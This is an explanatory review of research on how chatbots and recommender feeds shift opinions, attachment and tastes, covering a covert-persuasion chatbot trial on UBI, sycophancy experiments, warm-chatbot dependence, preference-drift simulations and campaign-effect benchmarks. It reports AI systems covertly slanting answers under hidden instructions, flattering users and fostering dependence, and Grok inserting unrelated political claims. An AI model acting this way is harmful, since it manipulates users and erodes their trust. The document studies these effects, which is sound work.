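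The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The overt group answered within minutes of discussing UBI, while someone in the covert group might have last seen it mentioned weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among the 24% of respondents who'd had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the day before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who'd had one in the previous seven days. An effect that fades over time would produce this pattern, but so could chance, and people who talk about money just before a survey aren't a random sample.

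The overt group could also see which opinions the chatbot was promoting, so a demand effect may have inflated their result. Subtracting 0.13 SD, the average bound on demand effects from the economics experiments, would still leave 0.23 SD.

### Few messages, and weak ones

The covert chatbot seems to have failed both because people rarely received its arguments and because the arguments didn't persuade the people who received them.

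After five weeks, UBI had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home screen, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had come across UBI at least once. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had even fewer chances to raise other political topics, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

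To find out how well the arguments worked on people who received them, the researchers couldn't just compare those people with everyone else, because people who ask about jobs and money may differ in other ways. They instead used the randomised groups. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction could affect opinions only through these arguments, the whole average effect of 0.034 SD must have come from about half of the group. The average effect on that half was therefore about twice as large:

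0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Velez and colleagues estimate the effect of receiving the chatbot's arguments at 0.068 SD, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.136. If everyone had received them, the effect would probably have been less than a fifth of that of an overt conversation. By these estimates, rare exposure reduced the covert effect to about half of the overt one, and weaker messages reduced it to about a fifth of that.

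The choice of models doesn't explain why the effect was so small. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a direct conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. But the covert conversations contained much less about UBI, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named it, compared with 212 in an overt one. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, 54 words would move opinions by about 0.09 SD, which is compatible with the estimate of 0.068. Attention probably matters too, since someone who wants help with a budget has little reason to think about a passing remark on UBI.

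The researchers also looked for signs that more messages had more effect. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction added, to predict how many chances to bring up UBI that person would create. The third of people with the most predicted chances later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The effect on opinions was no larger among people with more predicted chances. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't increase the effect, because these groups differed by only about one short message, and the trial was too small to detect the effect of a single message.

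### What users noticed

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the service seemed biased and that it was trying to persuade them. Each difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The covert group was also less willing to keep using the service (by 0.14 points) or recommend it to a friend (by 0.13).

The four differences in people's views of the chatbot were all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, more than three times the hidden instruction's effect on their opinions about UBI. The researchers conclude that covert persuasion could make a company lose users, and that arguing more forcefully would make the slant easier to detect.

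The only evidence for that drawback is what people said they would do. The two groups trusted the service about equally and sent about the same number of messages. But participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so they had a reason to keep using the chatbot even if they liked it less.

### Easier and harder than real life

Some features of the trial made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on UBI should be easy to change, and the payments and suggested economic questions created more opportunities to influence them. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

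Other features of the study made persuasion harder. A determined company could train its model to be persuasive rather than just adding an instruction, or have it draw on biased sources. It would also have more than a few weeks to earn users' trust. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on every political subject instead of promoting one policy. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, a user who has ten conversations a week would have about four or five on these subjects in eight weeks. A slanted answer might have more influence than a passing remark because the user would already be asking about the subject,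 as in the experiments with slanted chatbots and historical summaries. The researchers argue that a broad slant would also give outside auditors more chances to notice it. Their trial doesn't show how much a broad slant would change opinions.

### Attachment to the chatbot

A chatbot can also change people without promoting a view, for example by making them want to use it more. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Among other outcomes, they measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

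People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. These comparisons adjusted for people's scores at the start of the study. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so self-selection could explain the pattern. For example, someone going through a lonely month might use ChatGPT more and also become more attached to it. Most people reported little dependence, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

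The effects of the assigned conditions are less clear. The first version of the paper reported that, after adjusting for time spent, people who used voice were less dependent than people who used text. But the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias a comparison between randomised groups. A summary of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no main effects of the assigned conditions.

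The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for 21 days with people who played word games instead. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but not after three.

The best evidence of a change in what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary how much it behaved like a friend. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and showed interest in getting closer to the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk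 to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who'd used a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised this intention by 7.5 points. The warm versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

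Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, as can happen with addictive drugs. One strength of the design is that the researchers randomised the chatbot's warmth and asked about AI companionship in general. But people's intentions may not match their later use. The study also compared warm and cold versions, so the gap may exist partly because a month with a cold chatbot put people off.

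In a parallel study, people had only one conversation, and warmth had no detectable effect on their intentions a month later. This suggests that repetition matters, but comparing the two studies doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other. Also, people who talked for four weeks answered right after their last conversation, while the others had a month for any effect to fade.

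The month of conversations with a warm version of the chatbot also made people 4.9 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI is really conscious or has feelings, although most still didn't believe it. The covert arguments about UBI moved opinions by only about 1.2 points on the same scale. One likely reason for the difference is that the warm chatbot was friendly in every conversation, while UBI came up in about one in thirty.

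### Personalised chatbots

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the common expectation that chatbots become more influential as they get more information about their users. In a trial that lasted only five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, one had access to earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

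People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, but personalisation made no detectable difference to any of this. After the first session, though, people were slightly less inclined to take a personalised chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you already may feel presumptuous.

All three groups also became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes over time mainly to repeated use. That is plausible, but everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so some of the changes could come from repeatedly answering the same questions. Personalisation also had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial and in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

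### Chatbots that agree with the user

Chatbots often flatter users or agree with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean, unlike the covert chatbot. Most experiments on the effects of sycophancy have lasted a single session.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported three single-session experiments with 3,285 people in total in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

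Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts were the main cause of the change in opinions, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the evidence that facts also account for much of the effect of overt persuasion.

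A chatbot may have this effect even when it isn't told to agree. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), another single-session experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind a series of numbers. An ordinary GPT model behaved much like one told to supply examples that confirmed the person's guess, and people's confidence rose by 0.24 SD.

Sycophancy also affects how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also ran three single-session experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On seven-point scales, those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those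 with a non-sycophantic one, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

In the two experiments based on imaginary conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply matched the judgment of a crowd of readers that the user was in the wrong. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of praise with the effect of criticism.

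In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one for comparison, or none. They followed participants for three weeks, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from their chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility and did not make people significantly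 more certain of their views than the neutral one did.

The weaker preference for human advice appeared early in the trial and lasted all three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years. They also did not measure political opinions, so it is unclear whether weeks of agreement would make those opinions steadily more extreme or most of the change would come in the first conversation.

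## Simulations of how preferences drift over time

The randomised experiments on feeds and chatbots ran for about three months at most, and many lasted a single session, but people worry about the effects of years of use. To study longer periods, researchers often simulate users in software. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, explain that experiments on real platforms are short, hard to reproduce and limited by what the platforms allow. In a simulation, researchers also know each user's true taste, which no platform's logs contain, because they specified it themselves.

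### Two models that start the same way

A full model of drifting preferences has four parts: a user's taste, a rule for how the user chooses from a menu, a recommender that learns from those choices, and a rule for how exposure changes taste. Many simulations leave out the last part and keep tastes fixed.

Suppose Ana's taste for jazz is *x* = 0.60, on a scale from 0 (only pop) to 1 (only jazz). She plays each genre in proportion to her taste, so her streaming service can learn *x* from her plays. The service then favours the genre she plays more, and the share of jazz it shows her is

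*s* = *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

With *x* = 0.60, this is 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.69. Suppose that each round of exposure moves her taste 5% of the way toward what she sees:

new *x* = *x* + 0.05 (*s* − *x*)

Her taste rises to 0.605, the service shows her slightly more jazz, and over many rounds her taste drifts toward 1. If she had started at 0.40, it would have drifted toward 0.

Now suppose that her original taste pulls her back with equal strength:

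new *x* = *x* + 0.05 (*s* − *x*) + 0.05 (0.60 − *x*)

In this model, her taste settles at 0.75. The service is then showing her 90% jazz, so the push up (0.90 − 0.75) equals the pull down (0.75 − 0.60).

| Round | Taste without a pull back | Taste with a pull back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| 10 | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.75 |

The first step is the same in both models because Ana hasn't yet moved away from 0.60, so nothing pulls her back. After ten rounds, the models differ by only about one point out of 100, and data from a short study could easily fit both. But Ana eventually loses all interest in pop in one model, while in the other she only comes to like jazz somewhat more. The reliability of a long-run forecast therefore depends on how strong the evidence is for the rule it uses to model changes in taste.

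### Narrowing without any change of taste

Some simulations show that recommenders can greatly change what people consume even if their tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user picked one. Users favoured appealing items and items near the top of the list. To be picked over the item in first place, an item in tenth place had to be about 6.3 times as appealing.

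The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the two users' consumption overlapped. For example, if Ana and Ben have each played ten albums and share five of them, they have played 15 different albums between them, so their overlap is 5 ÷ 15, or a third. The researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

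When a recommender was trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then fell back. When it was retrained every round on the users' latest choices, overlap kept rising above the benchmark, but users didn't get more value from what they consumed. This happened with all four standard methods tested. The users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap.

The effect of list position in this model approximates real click rates, but Chaney and colleagues assumed fixed tastes. Their result therefore shows that people's consumption can become more alike even when their tastes don't change.

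*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulates users with fixed tastes to explain why studies of YouTube reached different results. Automated accounts that followed recommendations came across a growing share of problematic videos, but panels of real viewers showed no such trend on average.

The model has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The 75 far-right videos, 12.5% of the total, appeal strongly to only a few users. In one simulation, users started with a far-right video and then picked at random from their recommendations, as an automated account might. The far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In the other simulation, users were more likely to pick videos that appealed to them. On average, they watched fewer far-left and far-right videos than they would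 have chosen from the whole catalogue. Most users passed over these videos when the recommender offered them, and the recommender learned from that.

The result depends on how few people like a topic, not on how extreme it is, so it could apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their paper to an "existence proof" because it shows that one simple model can produce both findings, but they did not test other settings. The model also keeps tastes fixed, so it can't show whether watching a few far-right videos would make someone want more.

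Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two more years of shopping. They varied the adoption rate, the chance that a customer picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently. At higher adoption rates, each customer's purchases were more varied, but with most algorithms, customers as a group concentrated more on the same popular products.

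A second paper, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening data from the music site Last.fm and tracked variety month by month. Each person's consumption became less varied over time at every adoption rate. The two findings are compatible, because someone who follows every recommendation can end up with more variety than someone who follows none, even if both have less than they started with.

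The researchers attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop between users and recommenders. However, the adoption rates they tested include zero, at which nobody ever picks a recommended item, so the recommender can't have caused the narrowing there. The rule for independent choices is a more likely cause. By assumption, 40% of the items that a user considers are ones she has consumed most often, 40% are generally popular and only 20% are new to her. (The researchers did estimate from the data how readily each person tried new things.)

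The measure of variety may also contribute. It is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if someone has bought everything equally often and rises as her purchases become more unequal. A customer who has bought coffee and four other products once each scores 0. If she then buys coffee five more times, her score rises to 0.4, even though she may only be restocking.

The effects on similarity between users varied widely. With three of the eight algorithms, the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled as adoption rose from none to full. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%. A simulation with one algorithm and one dataset is therefore a weak basis for claims about recommenders in general.

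### Models in which tastes change

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item, *μ*, changes each time the recommender shows it to her. She clicks with probability 1 / (1 + e^−*μ*). In the basic rule, a click raises *μ* by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers *μ* by the same amount.

Suppose *μ* is 0.5 and the step is 0.01. The user clicks 62% of the time, so her interest changes on average by

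0.01 × (0.62 − 0.38) = +0.0024

If *μ* is −0.5, it falls by 0.0024 on average. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to become strong ones.

The researchers proved that a user's interest in an item goes to an extreme if the system keeps showing it forever, under two conditions. Each change in interest must be limited in size, and the average push away from the middle must stay above some minimum once interest is strong. In their simulations, interests became extreme fastest when the recommender knew them exactly, more slowly when it had to learn them, and slowest when it recommended items at random. The researchers propose adding new items continually so that the system doesn't have to show any of them too often.

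The result depends mostly on the second condition. That condition would not hold if a user's original taste pulled her back more strongly the further she moved, as in the second model of Ana. Jiang and colleagues assumed their rule, and they acknowledge that we typically don't know how real users' interests change.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, borrowed a rule from models of political polarisation. People move toward things they already like and away from things they dislike. If *p* is the user's list of weights and *q* is the item's list of scores, each scaled to length 1, the rule is

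new *p* = *p* + *η* (*p · q*) *q*, rescaled to length 1

where *η* sets how easily the user's taste changes. Suppose Ana's taste is (0.8, 0.6), for pop and jazz, and *η* is 0.5. The service plays her a jazz track, (0, 1), which she likes by 0.6. Her taste becomes (0.8, 0.9), or (0.66, 0.75) after rescaling. Her liking for jazz has risen from 0.6 to 0.75, and after five such tracks it is about 0.98.

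Under this rule, a recommender can get nearly perfect scores by finding one item a user mildly likes and recommending it repeatedly. It needs to learn almost nothing about the user, because the user's taste shifts to match the recommendation. If many users get the same item, their tastes become alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

They also designed a recommender that leaves tastes nearly unchanged. It picks at random from a mix of items whose effects balance around the user's original taste, so Ana would get some pop and some jazz. Their proof assumes that the catalogue is varied enough, that the recommender knows the user's original taste, and that the user's taste changes less easily over time.

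Dean and Morgenstern also assumed their rule, and they used no human data. They cite evidence that people get bored with recommendations that are too similar, which would push tastes in the opposite direction, but their model leaves out boredom. They leave open how to estimate the real dynamics.

Users might also notice the drift and resist it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a theoretical paper, compares people who keep clicking at a fixed rate with people who gradually stop. Those who stop stay closer to their original opinions in the long run, but give up the enjoyment of the content. That users gradually stop clicking is another assumption, but the comparison shows how much a forecast can change if users react to the system.

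### Learning the rule from records of behaviour

Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how preferences change instead of specifying the changes by hand. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The network predicts each choice by estimating the user's current preferences and then applying an assumed choice rule. Researchers can then simulate a different recommender with the network to estimate how that system would change people's preferences.

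They also used their simulation to compare three recommenders. One aimed only for immediate engagement. The second used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole sequence of choices. The third did the same but with a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences and from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

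| Recommender | Value by users' current preferences | Value by their original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-run engagement produced the highest engagement, but users would have found the recommendations worthless by their original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised system also performed better overall when the researchers used the neural network's estimates in place of the users' true preferences.

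However, the records came from simulated users. Carroll and colleagues adapted the rule for these users from an economic theory in which people partly choose preferences that will be easy to satisfy. They also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so the long-run system could do better by shifting users toward those preferences. They needed simulated users to check the network's estimates against true preferences, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real people.

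This method is the most promising of these approaches because it could run on real logs. But each simulated record contained only ten choices, and the two models of Ana differed by at most about a point over ten rounds. With real users, researchers could check only whether the network predicted choices correctly, and two rules that predict the same choices now may imply very different preferences in five years.

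### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers now use language models to simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys and games. A language model wrote a profile of each buyer from real Amazon records. In each of 15 rounds, it picked one item from each buyer's recommendations and gave a reason, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. Every few rounds, the language model reviewed each buyer's history and rewrote the profile.

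The researchers compared traditional recommenders with generative ones, which produce a code for an item piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. The generative recommenders generally showed each user a wider range of items, and different users' recommendations became similar more slowly. Larger generative models were also better at keeping niche items available.

This design instructs a language model to update a simulated buyer's profile instead of calculating her change in taste with an equation. Yang and colleagues also keep the original profile as an anchor, which resembles the pull back toward 0.60 in the second model of Ana. How far the buyer drifts may therefore depend partly on how strictly the instructions require the model to stay close to that profile.

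*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tracked the interests of real and synthetic users over three months. The average drift rate was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for synthetic ones. Real users' interests changed smoothly and somewhat randomly, while synthetic users' interests stayed rigid and then shifted abruptly. Yang and colleagues' study used different simulated users, but if its simulated buyers were similarly rigid, the simulation would understate how much tastes change, whatever the cause.

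Simulated users may also fail to follow their specifications. Designers usually give them one set of traits for what they like and another for how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines how the browsing traits can interfere with the preferences, so that making users more active would also change their tastes. According to the paper, researchers have paid little attention to this because they usually report only average satisfaction.

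Some teams check simulated users against real behaviour. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared them with randomised tests of food recommendations and found that placing the simulated users in a realistic daily routine made their choices more like people's. This is useful for predicting which of two menus people will order from this week, but it is much weaker evidence about how their tastes will change over several years.

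*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes simulators that generate training data for recommenders, so errors in simulated drift could also matter outside research. If the simulated users' tastes hardly change, the data will contain little information about how a recommender might change real users' tastes.

### What a simulation can establish

None of these simulations based its rule for taste change on measurements of how exposure changes real people's tastes, so we can't use them to predict how far the tastes of Spotify or YouTube users will drift. They can show that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions and that some inferences are invalid. For example, given Chaney and colleagues' result, we can't conclude that listeners' tastes have converged just because their playlists have become more similar.

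Simulations can also compare recommenders, but a ranking is convincing only if it holds under several plausible rules for how preferences change. In Dean and Morgenstern's example, recommending the same jazz track repeatedly works very well if people who like it come to like it more with each play, but poorly if they get bored.

Simulations are perhaps most useful for showing researchers what to measure. The two models of Ana are hard to tell apart until the service stops pushing her toward jazz. If her taste has reached 0.75 and the service then shows her exactly the mix she likes, exposure no longer pushes her either way. She then stays at 0.75 in the model without a pull back, but loses half of the change in about 14 rounds in the model with one. Researchers could estimate the pull by shifting people's recommendations for some months, restoring a neutral mix and then measuring their tastes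 repeatedly.

The predicted drift depends heavily on the strength of that pull. In Velez and colleagues' side experiment, the effect of a chatbot conversation on opinions about social media roughly halved every four weeks, equivalent to a pull back of about 16% a week. If Ana's taste in music behaved the same way, and exposure still pushed it by 5% a week, it would settle at about 0.64 instead of 0.75. Changing only the pull, which is unmeasured, therefore removes nearly three-quarters of the predicted drift. The 5% is invented, though, and opinions after one conversation may be a poor guide to musical taste after years of listening.

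## Minimal effects or cumulative influence

In experiments on everyday use of feeds and chatbots, most measured effects on political opinions are around 0.1 SD or smaller. These systems may have little influence on what people think, or their influence may build up over years while each experiment captures only a few weeks of it. Political scientists have had much the same argument about election campaigns since the 1940s, and their experiments provide benchmarks for both interpretations.

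### The case for minimal effects

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, repeated one experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. Each week, they randomly assigned people to watch either a current campaign advertisement or one for car insurance, then gave everyone a short survey. In total, they made 59 comparisons, using 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

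The average effects were small, and the researchers found little sign of large effects on some people or from some advertisements. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The true effects on ratings varied between experiments with an estimated SD of 0.07 points, so even an advertisement two SDs better than average would move ratings by only about 0.19 points.

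*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 existing field experiments and similar studies to examine the effects of real campaigns' letters, phone calls, visits and advertisements.

| Election | When campaigns contacted voters | Average effect on vote (percentage points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General | In the last two months | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) |
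| General | Earlier, measured immediately | 2.1 (−0.2 to 4.5) |
| General | Earlier, measured later | −0.6 (−2.5 to 1.4) |
| Primary | Any time | 4.5 (−1.4 to 10.4) |
| Ballot measure | Any time | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.0) |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess in "The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" is that contact near a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They added nine studies of door-to-door canvassing, in which the average effect was zero. They suggest that party labels on the ballot and the news coverage voters have already seen leave a campaign with little to add. Persuasion seems to work better in ballot measures and primaries, which have no party labels to guide voters.

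The results also fit the psychologist Carl Hovland's 1959 explanation of why laboratory experiments find larger effects than surveys of everyday life. Everyone in a laboratory experiment receives the message, whereas in everyday life people mostly choose messages they already agree with. Experimenters also tend to pick topics people easily change their minds about, and to measure opinions soon after the message. Most of the chatbot experiments share these features.

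Simon (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, arguing that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people are generally sceptical of political messages and will probably discount what they hear from chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and news media.

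One might object that chatbots are too persuasive for these benchmarks to apply. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments with 18,978 conversations. The chatbots were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

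But Kalla and Broockman's canvassers had real conversations with voters too, and still had no measurable effect on votes near a general election. If canvassers' effect is that small, even a chatbot three times as persuasive would change few votes. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although every campaign has access to the technology. This lack of evidence is weaker support for minimal effects, because a shift of about a percentage point in a real election would be very hard to trace to a chatbot.

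### The case for cumulative influence

The advertising experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands of them. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter a great deal if they added up over many viewings. Someone who uses a feed or chatbot every day for years gets far more exposure than any of these experiments provided.

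Rival campaigns also push voters in opposite directions, while a slant in a popular chatbot pushes all its users the same way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recounts that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a slant in answers to ordinary political questions would be less obvious. Competing chatbots might not cancel out such a slant, since nearly all the models Potter and colleagues tested preferred the same presidential candidate.

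Small effects can also decide close elections. Suppose a million people vote, and the first candidate would normally beat the second by 5,000 votes. Half of the voters use a chatbot slanted toward the second candidate, and it gets one in 100 of them to switch from the first candidate to the second. Each of these 5,000 switches changes the margin by two votes, so the second candidate wins by 5,000. At Kalla and Broockman's rate of one in 800, only 625 people would switch, and the first candidate would still win by 3,750.

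Research on Fox News covers longer exposure than most experiments. *The Fox News Effect* (2006) compared how voting changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in towns where cable companies had introduced the channel and towns where they hadn't. It estimated a Republican gain of less than one percentage point. Most people in the towns with the channel probably watched little of it, so the effect on regular viewers could have been much larger. However, cable companies didn't choose the towns at random, and it's unclear from the total whether the effect grew over the years or mostly appeared in the first few weeks.

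David Broockman and Joshua Kalla later tested how watching CNN affects regular Fox News viewers. CJR (2022) reports that they recruited about 800 of these viewers, who said they watched Fox an average of 14 hours a week, and paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. The paid group averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week. According to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published paper, these viewers learned new information and their attitudes became more moderate.

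This is evidence against a strong version of the minimal-effects reading, because even committed partisans changed their views when their exposure changed a lot. But participants were paid to watch, and few Fox viewers would otherwise choose six hours of CNN a week, so the experiment also has the weakness that Hovland described.

### How small effects add up

The case for cumulative influence depends on how quickly changes in opinion fade. Suppose a slanted chatbot moves Ana's opinion by 0.03 SD each week, and half of the accumulated change survives to the next week. She has moved by 0.03 SD after the first week, 0.045 after the second (half of 0.03, plus another 0.03), and 0.0525 after the third.

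The total stops growing when the weekly addition equals the weekly loss:

*e* = (1 − *r*) × total

total = *e* / (1 − *r*)

For Ana, the limit is 0.03 ÷ 0.5, or 0.06 SD. If 90% of the effect survived each week, the limit would be 0.03 ÷ 0.1, or 0.30 SD.

| Share surviving each week (*r*) | After 1 week (SD) | After 8 weeks | After 26 weeks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
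| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.78 | None |

The best evidence on *r* comes from follow-up surveys of people who had talked with a chatbot. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which is equivalent to an *r* of about 0.8 a week. An effect that halves every four weeks has an *r* of 0.84. At these rates, the eventual total is five or six times the weekly effect. Research on campaigns also suggests that persuasion fades. Kalla and Broockman found that early persuasion had disappeared by the time of later surveys, and Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) describe an emerging consensus that the effects of political messages fade quickly.

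There is less evidence on *e*, because most experiments measure one advertisement or conversation rather than a typical week. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion comes closest, with a total effect of 0.034 SD. If *r* is 0.8 and every week had the same effect, eight weeks would produce 4.2 times the weekly effect, so *e* would be about 0.008 SD. The limit would then be about 0.04 SD, hardly more than the trial found. (Exposure actually increased in the last three weeks, so this is only a rough guide.)

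But if *r* were 0.99, the same result after eight weeks would imply an eventual total of about 0.44 SD. So a short trial that finds a tiny effect can't rule out a large long-run effect unless we also know how fast the effect fades. The follow-up surveys make 0.99 look implausible for a single conversation, since 96% of the effect would remain after a month. Repetition could make opinions last longer, but the surveys didn't test that.

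The formula also assumes that the same share fades every week. If 10% of each week's effect were permanent instead, which the follow-up surveys can't rule out, then with an *e* of 0.03 SD the permanent part would grow by 0.003 SD a week, or about 0.16 SD a year, and never level off.

Effects might not add up at all. If Ana has already heard that a subsidy would take money from schools, hearing it again may not change her opinion. Coppock and colleagues tested this by comparing battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, with other states. They found no significant difference in the effect of one more advertisement, and suggest that this effect may not depend on how many others people have seen.

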